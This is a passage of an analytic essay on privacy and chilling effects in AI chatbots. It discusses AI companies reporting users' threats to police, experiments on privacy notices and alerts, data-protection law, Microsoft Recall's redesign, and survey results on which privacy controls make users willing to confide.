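- **San Francisco, August.** A user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Brinsa, relying on *The San Francisco Standard*, writes that the messages came on a Friday and that Anthropic called the police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September.
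- **Florida, September.** A woman wrote that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office and, a day later, that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, employees read them and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and court records list a felony charge. The sheriff said that she used AI like a "diary".
- **South Korea, November.** 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, reports that a man in his forties, annoyed by one of Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic informed the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Eight days after the message, officers went to his apartment while a special unit stood by. They found no explosives and decided he was not dangerous.

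All three users gave an innocent explanation, and people who meant their threats might well have given the same one. Anthropic could hardly have ignored a user who claimed to have bought a rifle to kill its chief executive. But the delays of four and eight days show how hard it is to prevent imminent harm through referrals.

The Florida charge is based on a law against written threats of a mass shooting, so prosecutors are treating the user's message to Claude as the crime itself, and not just as evidence that she was planning a shooting. The sheriff's office would not have seen the message if Anthropic had not passed it on. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the user apparently didn't know that employees could read her chats. If so, she may not have thought she was threatening anyone.

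Nothing is lost if these cases deter people from making real threats, but they could also deter people from lawfully writing something that resembles a threat, such as a murder scene in a novel or a woman's message that she could kill her abusive husband.

### A small chance that users can't calculate

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. As Rijo points out, the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or whether the number was rising. OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, but the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country.

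These referrals are separate from government requests for users' data and court orders to keep or hand over chats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026. OpenAI volunteered more reports in three months than it received requests for content in six, though one request may cover several users. It also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in those six months, but the figure of 200 evidently excludes these.

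According to O'Leary's letter, ChatGPT has "hundreds of millions" of users. If we assume 500 million, 200 referrals a quarter mean that about one user in 2.5 million is reported each quarter, or one in 625,000 each year. Suppose a user would find a visit from the police as bad as losing $50,000. Then a year's risk should worry her about as much as losing eight cents. The risk is much lower for a user who asks how soon a syphilis test becomes reliable, because nothing in her question suggests violence.

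The average is a poor guide to the risk for people who do write about violence. Suppose one user in a thousand types something angry or frightening about a real person during the quarter. That makes 500,000 people, and if all the referrals came from this group, one in 2,500 of them would be reported. To judge his risk, a man who wants to talk about his rage at his brother would need to know how his words compare with the rest of the group's. He can't find out, because OpenAI doesn't publish examples of chats that fall just short of a referral.

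When OpenAI's reviewers looked for a target, a means and a time, users could at least guess that venting without a plan was safe. OpenAI had a good reason to adopt more flexible criteria, since a person planning an attack may never type all three. But the change also makes it harder for people with no plan to know whether they will be reported.

Users may fear the review as well as the referral, because an employee reads a flagged chat before anyone decides whether to report it. If, hypothetically, reviewers dismissed 99 flags for every one they referred, they would read the chats of 20,000 people in a quarter. Someone who fears embarrassment more than arrest would care more about that number than about the number of referrals. Users never learn whether anyone read their chats, so even after a hundred uneventful conversations they can't be sure that nobody did.

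Kaleva and colleagues use protection motivation theory, a psychological account of how people respond to threats, to explain why only some dangers deter people. People protect themselves when a harm seems severe and plausible, when they feel vulnerable to it, and when they know an easy precaution that works. An arrest is severe, and news reports make it seem plausible. Closing the chat window is easy and has no immediate downside, even if going without the answer does great harm later. People may therefore avoid a risk they would accept if they knew its size. In the Swiss experiment, a single short article about surveillance made participants a little less comfortable. Anthropic's referrals have led to several such articles.

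The number of people reported is a poor measure of the number affected. If one user in a thousand dropped one worthwhile question per quarter for fear of being reported, 500,000 questions would go unasked, or 2,500 for every referral. The referrals may still be justified, since one prevented murder could outweigh all the lost questions, most of which might matter little.

### People who need to talk and people in danger

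Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist, makes the main case against expanding reports to the police. He argues that people tell chatbots about their distress because the conversation feels private and free of judgment. If they learn that a company may send what they write to the police, using criteria they can't see, the most vulnerable may stop confiding. In March 2026, he wrote that nobody had studied the effect on people's willingness to seek help.

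The argument is strongest for people who have violent thoughts and don't want to act on them. They have the most to lose from a misunderstanding and may have nobody else to tell. If they don't mention these thoughts, the assistant can't calm them or suggest a therapist, and the company loses the warning its reporting depends on.

Supporters of reporting reply that some of these people will kill someone, and that a company with evidence of this shouldn't keep it to itself. Talking to a chatbot also doesn't always calm people. The analyst in Florida confided in ChatGPT for two months, and his threats grew to include his former girlfriend's family. If OpenAI had kept his threats secret, he could have continued confiding in ChatGPT, but she would have remained in danger.

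Whether AI companies should report users to the police depends partly on how many people would stop confiding in chatbots and what those conversations would have done for them. Suppose 1,000 people tell an assistant about violent thoughts, and ten of them will attack someone. The company begins reporting, and 40% of the 1,000 stop confiding. Six of the ten attackers still write about their plans, and the police stop half of them, which prevents three attacks. Meanwhile, 396 people who weren't going to attack anyone have lost a place to talk about their thoughts. Many of us would accept that loss. But if the conversations had been keeping four of those 396 from violence, reporting would cause more attacks than it prevented. If chatbots instead tend to feed violent fantasies, some people would be better off not confiding in them, and the case for reporting would be stronger.

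OpenAI has raised a similar worry, telling BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. Yet *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has decided to let ChatGPT end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and to suspend some users after several such chats. These measures may stop ChatGPT from encouraging a violent fantasy, but they also cut off people who are trying to talk themselves out of one.

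Defenders of reporting often compare AI companies to therapists, who promise confidentiality but may have to break it. The classic case is *Tarasoff*, which 虎嗅网 also cites. In 1969 a student in California killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. The state's supreme court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. People still go to therapy even though many American states now require or allow therapists to warn of such threats.

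Comparing AI companies to therapists supports the principle that confidentiality has limits, but the two differ. A therapist normally explains the limits at the first session, so a patient can decide what to say. She knows the patient, can ask whether he means it, and can see him again the next day. She doesn't use software to scan the private remarks of hundreds of millions of people for signs of danger. Courts and professional bodies also decide when she must disclose what a patient has said. American law allows a company to disclose chats voluntarily in an emergency but, as 虎嗅网 notes, sets no particular safety standard for doing so.

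*Tarasoff* also shows that telling the police may not be enough. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff. In the Florida case, officers probably protected the former girlfriend by going to see her and looking at the messages she had saved.

Critics disagree about the remedy. Bélisle-Pipon wants the Canadian Parliament to define when companies must report, and wants independent professionals, not company employees, to judge flagged chats. The law professor Michael Geist objects to lower reporting thresholds. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist worries that a duty to report at a lower threshold would spread to email, text messages and stored documents, since companies carry those too. Geist would start by making companies publish their standards and yearly totals of what they disclose.

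Both proposals would limit the kind of power that the republican theory of domination objects to, since companies now decide largely at their own discretion whom to report. Publishing the standards would probably do more for the man who is angry with his brother, because his fear comes from not knowing what gets reported. It would also help a would-be attacker stay just short of what gets reported. Companies could reduce that danger by describing the kinds of lawful conversation they don't report, such as fiction, anger without intent and questions about crime, while keeping secret the signals their software looks for.

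### Abortion questions that people kept to themselves

Kaleva and colleagues' interviews offer some evidence of how fear of the authorities affects chatbot users, though the interviews concerned reproductive health, not violence. The 18 participants were between 22 and 45 and had been assigned female at birth. Nine lived in states that ban abortion and nine in states where it is legal. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

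Nine participants worried that the government could access or monitor such conversations. Some imagined a system that would flag certain words and use the person's IP address to work out that she was in Texas. One, from Tennessee, said that people in states with abortion bans should assume their data are "going straight to the authorities". Another feared that an old question about abortion could make a later miscarriage look like a crime.

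In the states with abortion bans, six participants said they avoided or would avoid asking a chatbot about abortion because of the legal risk, and two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five would ask and four would not, partly because some preferred other sources. The groups are too small to show how common this caution is, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if people respond to the risk they face.

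Fifteen of the 18 participants had withheld something from a chatbot, such as their name, age or details of their health. Many had asked more general questions and accepted more general answers. One participant in Virginia, where abortion is legal, created a separate account and hid their internet address to ask about period cramps. A woman in Tennessee wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but decided against it because she "didn't want to share that". Somebody having a miscarriage may need an answer quickly. The woman didn't say whether she got an answer elsewhere, or whether she was thinking of the police.

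Other participants did ask, and benefited. One in Ohio, where abortion is legal, described her symptoms during an abortion at home and asked how much bleeding should worry her. Someone who needed the same advice in a state with a ban might not have asked.

Kaleva and colleagues write that companies must comply with valid legal demands for data, but that there is "no evidence" of proactive surveillance by popular chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their paper appeared in April 2026, the same month OpenAI described how its software scans chats and its employees review them. O'Leary's letter in February had already shown that the company used such a process in June 2025. The claim no longer holds after the later referrals by OpenAI and Anthropic if "proactive surveillance" includes searching chats for danger and telling the police without being asked.

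The participants who imagined automated flags were therefore right about the method, but they may have been wrong about what it targets. The referrals in these news reports concern threats of violence, not abortion, and OpenAI's stated rule is about harm to others. However, OpenAI's April post doesn't mention abortion, and some American lawmakers regard abortion as harm to another person. A woman in Texas who reads the rule has to guess whether OpenAI would ever apply it to abortion.

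## Telling users they are profiled

OpenAI could state whether it would ever report a conversation about abortion, so that the woman in Texas would not have to guess. Companies could also tell each user what the assistant saves about her, what it infers and who may read it. But a user who reads such an explanation learns or remembers that a company is observing her, which may itself make her hold back.

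### Why tell users, and why it might backfire

The most familiar argument for disclosure is that people can't consent to something they don't know about. A user who thinks ChatGPT forgets each chat has not really agreed to a lasting profile, even if she accepted the terms of service. She might have agreed if the company had explained the profile, but the company should have let her decide.

Disclosure can also correct false fears. If a company explained where saved notes go and how to keep chats out of training, people who confuse memory with training could ask questions more freely. Disclosure reassures people only when the truth is less worrying than what they imagine. A user who believes that no employee reads chats will justifiably worry more after learning about human reviewers.

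A third argument for disclosure is that once a company describes its practices in public, others can check whether the description is true, even if users never read it. Researchers could show that ChatGPT saved health details against OpenAI's policy only because OpenAI had published that policy.

The case against disclosure draws on Büchi and colleagues' proposal that people start to hold back when something makes surveillance noticeable. A privacy notice makes it noticeable. If this effect were large, the concealment objection to Calo's theory would become a practical problem, because companies that disclosed their profiling would inhibit users more than companies that hid it.

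### Experiments with notices

In an experiment with a nationally representative sample, the American communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff (2023) varied what people read in a website's privacy policy. One version mentioned cookies, the small files that let companies recognize a browser and follow it from site to site. Another mentioned content moderation, the policing of what users post. Both provoked negative feelings, but only the cookie version had a chilling effect on political expression. In an article for The Conversation, Stoycheff writes that cookie notices caused anger and fear and made people less willing to express opinions, search for information or go against the status quo. The findings about willingness rest on what participants said they would do rather than on observed behavior.

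The surveillance articles in the Swiss experiment may have silenced people just because they were more alarming than the neutral ones. Stoycheff's content moderation version helps with this problem. Participants reacted badly to both that version and the tracking version but held back only after reading about tracking, so unpleasant feelings alone probably don't explain the effect.

Some versions also justified the practice on national security grounds. This eased some of the fear but did not reduce the chilling effect, which suggests that people can feel less afraid and still keep quiet. But mentioning national security also implies that the government is interested in the data, so a less ominous explanation might have worked better.

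*Sharing is Daring*, an experiment on consent and prominent privacy prompts, similarly warns that making consent options prominent can "trigger the very effects that privacy law intends to curb".

Notices can also drive customers away. *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Brough, Norton and colleagues, 2022) reports a field study and five online experiments, with nearly 20,000 participants in total. Formal privacy notices reduced trust and interest in buying, even when they emphasized protection, although most of the managers surveyed expected a notice to make customers feel more secure. The title refers to the way bulletproof glass protects visitors but also makes them wonder why they need protecting.

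Today in Digital's interview with Aaron Brough, *The Uncomfortable Truth About Privacy Consent Banners*, describes the field study, which ran for seven days at Borrowell, a Canadian financial company. Borrowell's nine-step sign-up process asks for details such as income, date of birth and access to a credit report. On the first screen, a random half of visitors saw only a link to the privacy policy. The others saw the same link below an explanation of how Borrowell protected personal information. Significantly fewer of the second group enrolled, and Brough estimates that showing the explanation could cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

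Both groups had access to the same policy, so the explanation changed what visitors noticed, not what Borrowell could do with their data. But fewer sign-ups are not necessarily a harm, because someone who thinks briefly about privacy and decides not to share her credit report may have made a good decision. She loses a financial service she was considering, whereas a person who decides not to ask a health question may lose something she needs.

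The effect disappeared when customers already had a reason to distrust the company or when the notice included what the researchers call benevolence cues, such as "We care about protecting your privacy!" In one experiment, people were more interested in buying after seeing a notice with such a cue than after seeing no notice. David Norton, one of the researchers, suggests in Ohio State's *Online privacy notices* that any talk of privacy makes people defensive, and that friendly wording helps by showing that the company is on their side.

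This advice is useful for a company with good practices, but a company with bad ones can follow it just as easily. As Brough acknowledges, the friendly sentences give customers no legal protection. A company that added one to its assistant could make users more trusting while collecting as much data as before, which would make their beliefs less accurate.

Staying silent doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. In the last experiment, people also became less interested in buying when privacy information was conspicuously missing. A company that says nothing about an assistant's memory may therefore raise suspicion once users expect an explanation.

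In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) used browser histories to study whether knowing more about data collection makes people hold back. They reportedly found no chilling effect among students they had taught about it. If so, telling people about data collection does not necessarily make them hold back.

### What could explain the different results

Stoycheff asked people what they were willing to do, while Brough and colleagues studied sales. Browser histories are a closer measure of everyday behaviour. Many people worry about privacy without acting on it, so a notice could make them say they would hold back without changing much of what they look up.

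People's expectations probably matter too. Notices did no damage among already distrustful customers, perhaps because they learned nothing new about the danger. By the same reasoning, a notice about memory should most affect users who had never thought about the system remembering them, and they are also the users who most need to be told.

Another difference is that a lesson can explain what companies collect and what to do about it, whereas a standard notice mostly reminds people of a risk when they want to do something else. That would make the notice more chilling than the lesson. This is plausible, but testing it would require giving some people a lesson and others a notice, then measuring the same behaviour in both groups. The timing of a notice within a single visit seems to matter less. In an interview by Beck and Sanwal (2023), also titled *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, the researchers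 mention an unpublished study in which it made no significant difference whether people saw the privacy notice before or after the product description.

The researchers also told Beck and Sanwal that they expect the effect to weaken as notices become more common and people pay less attention to them. This would not be much of a success for disclosure, because people who ignore a notice don't learn anything from it either.

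### Do people care about being asked?

The survey of 300 American ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* included an experiment on what makes it acceptable to share their chats. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had been asked or told. For each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the use was appropriate and that it would concern them, giving 9,000 ratings of each kind.

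| Change in the scenario | Appropriate | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Chats not anonymized | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |

The recipient and the purpose had no significant effect. Participants judged a hospital about the same as a big technology company, and research into AI's risks about the same as personalized advertising.

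The researchers emphasize the value of asking people in advance, but in their data, telling people had almost as much effect, and both effects were small. In the baseline scenario, a US hospital received the chats to improve people's experience with AI, the user had consented, and the chats were anonymized. The estimated appropriateness rating was still only 41, below the neutral point of 50. Without any of those safeguards, it would have been about 34.

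The lack of an effect for recipient and purpose is surprising and may partly reflect hurried reading. Half of the participants finished the whole survey, including the 30 scenarios, in under 18 minutes. In a pilot, requiring people to spend at least five seconds on each scenario made the survey noticeably longer, so some had evidently been reading faster. The researchers dropped the requirement because participants disliked it. Someone skimming a scenario is more likely to notice the words "not anonymized" than to consider whether the data goes to a charitable foundation or an insurance company.

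The vignettes also can't show whether disclosure chills people's behavior. In every scenario the participant learns about the sharing, even when the person in the story doesn't, and the ratings don't measure how a user would behave after finding out. The ratings are evidence that people object to secrecy, which supports the view that secret profiling wrongs users.

When a company asks users for consent, their answers may depend more on the design of the question than on their preferences. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied cookie banners in a field experiment. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding some options behind extra clicks strongly shifted their choices towards those that were easier to reach. A company that wants permission to remember its users could get many more of them to agree by putting the option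 to refuse on a second screen.

### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that collects personal data must tell people what it will use the data for, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long the company will keep it. The regulation defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as health, interests or behaviour. An assistant that infers an illness from a user's questions and adjusts its answers could easily meet that definition.

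The regulation's most specific duty is to explain the logic of an automated decision, but it applies only when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, as when software refuses someone a loan. An assistant's tailored answer will rarely qualify. Under one of the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, companies should also tell people about profiling and its consequences. People can also request a copy of their data, which is how researchers obtained ChatGPT's saved notes.

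The EU's AI Act separately requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This does little for someone who knows ChatGPT is an AI but doesn't know it keeps notes about her.

*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on privacy or AI. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company takes less legal risk by saying little about memory than by making a false promise about it. California requires larger companies to tell residents what kinds of personal information they collect, why, and how long they keep it. Its law treats inferences that a company uses to build a profile as personal information, so residents can ask to see them. From January 2027, state rules will also require businesses to notify people before software makes a significant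 decision about them, such as on a job or a loan. As in Europe, an assistant's ordinary answers will seldom count as such decisions.

These rules generally don't require an assistant to show users their profile while building it, or to warn them before they send a sensitive message. A company can meet most of its duties to inform users with a privacy policy.

### Privacy policies and blunt warnings

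Gumusel and colleagues surveyed 267 American chatbot users recruited through social media and personal contacts. They found that participants rarely read privacy policies and knew little about them, though those who used chatbots often knew slightly more. Participants were moderately worried about privacy and reluctant to share details such as credit card numbers, but many were unsure how to protect themselves.

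Few users read privacy policies, so a policy is unlikely to inform many of them or make many of them censor themselves directly. They can still learn what it says from the news. A clause that lets a company report users to the police may go unnoticed for months and then appear in a story about an arrest, where it is more frightening than it would have been in a calm explanation at the start.

Google is blunter with Gemini, advising users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see or Google to use to improve its services. The warning is short enough to read, and Google is honest about the reviewers. But it advises users to withhold a question about syphilis just as they would a password. It also leaves users to manage the risk themselves, although Google could reduce that risk by letting fewer people read chats.

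A better warning would help someone ask a sensitive question. It could explain that reviewers see only some chats, if that is true, and point her to a type of chat that the assistant doesn't add to its memory. It could also suggest leaving out names. She would still know about the danger, but she could do something about it other than leaving the chat.

### Panels that show the profile

The memory pages of commercial assistants mostly show what the assistant has saved in words. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a prototype that showed users the impression a language model forms of them during a conversation. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an open model to estimate the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that the model attributed to the user. A dashboard beside the chat displayed these estimates and updated them after each message. Users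 could also change an estimate and see how the answers changed.

People who tried TalkTuner liked seeing the estimates of their traits and felt more in control, and the dashboard helped them notice biased answers. The prototype is now mainly of historical interest because it used a much older model and covered only four traits. But it dealt with inferences, the part of a user model that people control least.

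Seeing such a guess could also be unpleasant. A user who sees that the system has classed her as poor after three questions about rent may stop asking about money. People testing a prototype for researchers have little reason to hold back private questions, so their approval doesn't rule out that reaction.

How users come to see a panel may matter as much as what it contains. A panel that users open themselves will mostly attract people who are already thinking about privacy, and formal notices did no harm to customers who were already distrustful. A notification after every saved note would also reach everyone else, informing more people and probably unsettling more of them.

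### Alerts before sending

An alert can warn a user while she can still change her message. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* describes a tool of this kind, Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and uses models to reword it. The models' success rate of over 94% is based on only about 36 messages, which GPT-4o and two of the researchers judged. The two researchers also thought that around nine in ten of the rewordings still led to a useful answer. The tool was not tested on users.

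Such a tool could easily interrupt people too often. In the conversations the researchers studied, GPT-4o found personal details in more than half of the messages. Those conversations were probably more personal than most, since each had led to at least one saved note. Even so, a user who gets an alert after every second message will either learn to dismiss the alerts or start to feel that talking to the assistant is risky.

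Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested an alert on people in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*. They built an imitation of ChatGPT in which a privacy panel appeared when someone tried to send a name, address, date of birth or similar detail. The panel highlighted the detail and offered to remove it, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake one. It also gave access to the memory and training settings and answered common privacy questions. Users could ignore it and send the message anyway.

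Ten computer science students used the imitation in two sessions, first without the panel and then with it. They did ordinary tasks such as summarizing documents and drafting emails, using material containing invented personal details. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about privacy until it was over. At least a week before the first session and at least a week after the second, the researchers asked the students how to protect sensitive information when using ChatGPT.

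Before the sessions, all ten participants mentioned leaving sensitive information out, and three mentioned masking it, for example with a placeholder. Afterwards, only four mentioned leaving it out, but all ten mentioned masking it. Seven said the study had made them think more about privacy and be more careful. One said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots".

### Success or chill?

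The move from leaving details out to masking them is encouraging, because someone who masks a name can still ask the question. But the students may just have repeated what the panel had taught them. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues had no comparison group, and every student used the panel in the second session, so practice or the repeated survey could also have contributed to the change. The tasks were assigned and used made-up details, so the students had no private questions of their own that they might have avoided asking.

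One student's survey answers show why the new caution is hard to judge. Before the study, she said she typed long messages to ChatGPT when she felt overwhelmed and had confided fears she would find hard to tell a close friend. Afterwards, she wrote that companies could train their models on private data and that governments might even use such data for surveillance. She attributed her concern about training to the study. Her answers don't show whether she now leaves names out of her messages but still talks about her fears, which would mean the panel has helped her, or has stopped talking about them and has nobody else to tell, which would mean it has had a chilling effect.

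The panel would not have appeared for the user with the syphilis question, because it detects identifying details and her question contains no name, number or address. Many chilling effects concern the topic itself rather than such details.

Counting the sensitive details that people send can't show whether an alert worked as intended or discouraged them from asking questions. If an alert halves the number of such details, users may have replaced half of the names with placeholders and still asked everything they meant to ask. Or they may have abandoned the most personal tenth of their questions, which happened to contain half of the details.

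A better experiment would start with questions that people want answered. Participants could list them in advance without showing the researchers. The researchers would then randomly give each participant an assistant with the privacy alert, an ordinary assistant, or one with an equally annoying alert about something harmless, such as spelling. The third group is needed because any interruption may lead people to abandon a question. A few weeks later, participants would report how many of their questions they had asked the assistant, how many they had taken elsewhere and how many remained unanswered.

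The privacy alert would have succeeded if people who saw it revealed fewer unnecessary details but got as many answers as people who didn't. More unanswered questions among those who saw it would suggest that it discouraged them from asking. The researchers should also test whether participants understood the actual risks, since an alert that frightened some people and falsely reassured others could leave the total number of questions unchanged.

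Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose each person brings one question, and the alert reduces the share who get an answer from 90% to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group.

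## Doing less: Microsoft Recall, deletion and assistants that hold back

Explaining a profile to users doesn't change the profile. A company can also give users less to fear by holding less information about them. Microsoft did this under pressure with Recall, a Windows feature that records what appears on a user's screen.

### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, for a new line of computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, and AI software on the computer analyses the pictures so the owner can search for anything she has seen, such as a web page she half remembers. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) calls this a "completely private" photographic memory and says the pictures never leave the computer.

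Early testers found that anyone who got into the computer could see the pictures. According to Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024), Recall recorded everything users did in a large unencrypted database that was "trivially easy" to steal. jlund (2025), in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, quotes critics who called the feature "creepy" and a "privacy nightmare".

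In June 2024, before any customer had received Recall, Microsoft decided to keep it off unless the owner turned it on, and to require owners to identify themselves, for example with a face scan, before searching it. Microsoft also encrypted the search database and postponed the general release planned for June 18.

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a more thorough redesign from that September. Recall now handles its screenshots in an isolated part of memory that even an administrator can't read. Owners can remove Recall, exclude particular apps and websites, and delete what it has saved. Recall skips private browsing windows in supported browsers, and a filter tries to leave out passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) announced Recall's general release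 on April 25, 2025, still labeled a "preview", with Europe to follow later that year.

Recall's filter covers details, such as card numbers, that people already keep to themselves as a precaution. It helps against fraud but does little for someone who worries about a record of what she reads. A page about syphilis contains no card number, so Recall would save it unless she had opened it in a private window or excluded the site.

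Several app makers blocked Recall anyway. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began marking its Windows 11 window as protected content, as film players do, so that screenshots of it come out blank. jlund complains on Signal's blog that Microsoft had given developers no better way to keep Recall out. The block can stop screen readers and magnifiers from working, so Signal lets users switch it off after a warning. Sahib announced a similar block in the Brave browser in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*, and the ad blocker AdGuard added one too.

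Developers of messaging apps have a particular reason to object to Recall. The computer's owner chooses whether to turn it on, but her screen also shows messages from friends who never agreed to it.

### How much of the objection was to real risk

The unencrypted database was a real danger, and Microsoft's redesign reduced it. Some opposition continued, which suggests that some people objected to more than that danger. Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default* quotes AdGuard's view that "the very idea of background screen captures is unsettling", an objection that would apply even to a perfectly secure version. But TechSpot's *Privacy apps Signal, Brave, and AdGuard push back against Windows Recall* (2025) reports that AdGuard's developers also had practical objections, arguing that an intruder could easily get a PIN and that filters can miss sensitive data.

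Later events supported the practical worry. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher who had exposed the weakness of the 2024 version, found a way to extract data from the redesigned one in 2026. He considered the encryption sound, but malicious software running under the owner's account could collect the data once the owner had unlocked it. Microsoft closed his report in April 2026, saying that Recall was working as documented.

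With Recall, software with this much access could find pictures of months of activity, as well as the files and messages that happened to be on the computer. Microsoft has a point that such software could do plenty of damage without Recall, but it is still safest not to keep the pictures at all.

Microsoft has since tried a version that monitors users much less. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* describes Context Vault, an app in testing in October 2026 that searches only what users add to it by hand. The first reactions were still rather negative. People may dislike the idea of a recording computer whatever it records, or they may not have forgiven Microsoft for the 2024 launch. The remark in TechRadar's headline suggests another explanation, that some people just don't want the product.

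Risk therefore explains the 2024 outcry well, and unease explains part of what remained. These reports include no figures on how many people read or wrote less because of Recall, so the case is better evidence of what people object to than of a chilling effect.

The dispute was also partly about what Recall might do in the future. jlund points out that software running on a person's own computer could still scan her files and build a profile for advertisers. Microsoft says that Recall doesn't share its pictures and that any future sharing would require the user's explicit, informed action. A republican would reply that the user still depends on Microsoft to keep that promise, because Microsoft controls the updates.

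### Five ways to hold back

Recall collects nothing unless it is turned on, and even then it discards some of what it captures and does not share the rest with Microsoft. Assistants can hold back in similar ways, each with a different effect on the user who wants to know about syphilis tests.

| Form of restraint | What the assistant or company does | What the company still has |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting | The assistant runs on her phone, and her question never reaches the company | Nothing about the question |
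| Not inferring | It answers without concluding anything about her health or sex life | The question |
| Not keeping | The company deletes the chat and saves no memory of it | Nothing, if the deletion is complete |
| Not using or passing on | A memory exists, but it doesn't affect later answers or advertisements, and nobody else receives it | The question and the memory |
| Not mentioning | Later answers draw on the memory but never refer to it | The question, the memory and every use of them |

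An assistant that uses a memory without mentioning it is hardly holding back, because the profile and its effects stay the same. Suppose an assistant knows that a user is in debt, and she asks for birthday present ideas for her sister. If it doesn't use the memory, it suggests presents at a range of prices, as it would to anyone. If it uses the memory without mentioning it, it suggests only cheap ones. She may be glad of the cheap suggestions, but if she paid off the debt last month, she can't correct the assistant.

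The concealment objection to Calo's theory applies to an assistant designed never to mention what it remembers, because its users feel less watched even though it still has the memories. Silence can be considerate, as when a user opens her laptop in a meeting to ask for a lunch recipe and won't want a reference to last week's miscarriage on the screen. It becomes deceptive if the assistant denies having the memory when she asks, or if the company gives her no way to find out.

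### Why people like being able to delete

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, tested which kinds of control make people more willing to confide. They first examined 87 chatbot apps in August and September 2025 and found nine privacy and security controls that users could operate. They then surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant rated four of the nine controls, imagining a new chatbot with one control at a time. They used seven-point scales to rate how much the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they felt and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be.

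The results are odds ratios that compare each control with the ability to delete a conversation. A figure below 1 means participants tended to rate the control lower than deletion. Figures in italics are not statistically distinguishable from deletion.

| Control | Willingness | Felt protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete account and data | *1.07* | *1.11* | *0.74* |
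| Anonymous chat, not saved to history | *0.71* | 0.62 | *0.81* |
| No login needed | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Choice of private or shareable chats | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Memory switch | 0.40 | 0.32 | *0.93* |
| Extra login step, such as a texted code | 0.40 | *1.05* | 0.57 |
| Opt-out from training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Processing on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

For example, if 60% of people said the option to delete would make them more willing to use the chatbot, an odds ratio of 0.40 would mean 37.5% said the same about the memory switch.

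In that example, the switch would still attract many people. Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write that a control "reduced" willingness, but their coefficients show only that willingness was lower with that control than with deletion. The coefficients don't show whether people would prefer a chatbot with a memory switch to one without.

Participants expected an assistant with a memory switch to be as helpful as one with deletion, but they felt much less protected by the switch. Their comments help explain this. Many valued an assistant that knew their story, and one compared a chatbot without memory to seeing a new therapist every time. Another thought that the more an AI knew about you, the more it could "hold against you". Deletion lets people remove the record of one bad night and keep the useful history, while a switch can only turn memory on or off.

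Processing on the user's own device would protect the user most from the company, yet it scored lowest on willingness. One participant thought it meant continuing a chat on another device, and a second thought it would make the chatbot faster. Some who understood it expected a less capable assistant. Only 4% of those who rated on-device processing had used it for emotional conversations, while 46% of those who rated deletion had used deletion.

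So people can feel more protected by controls that protect them less. Deletion works only after the company has received the chat, and it may not undo what the system has already inferred or learned in training. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Of the 354 participants, 121 questioned whether such controls would work as promised, and 59 thought no control could really protect them.

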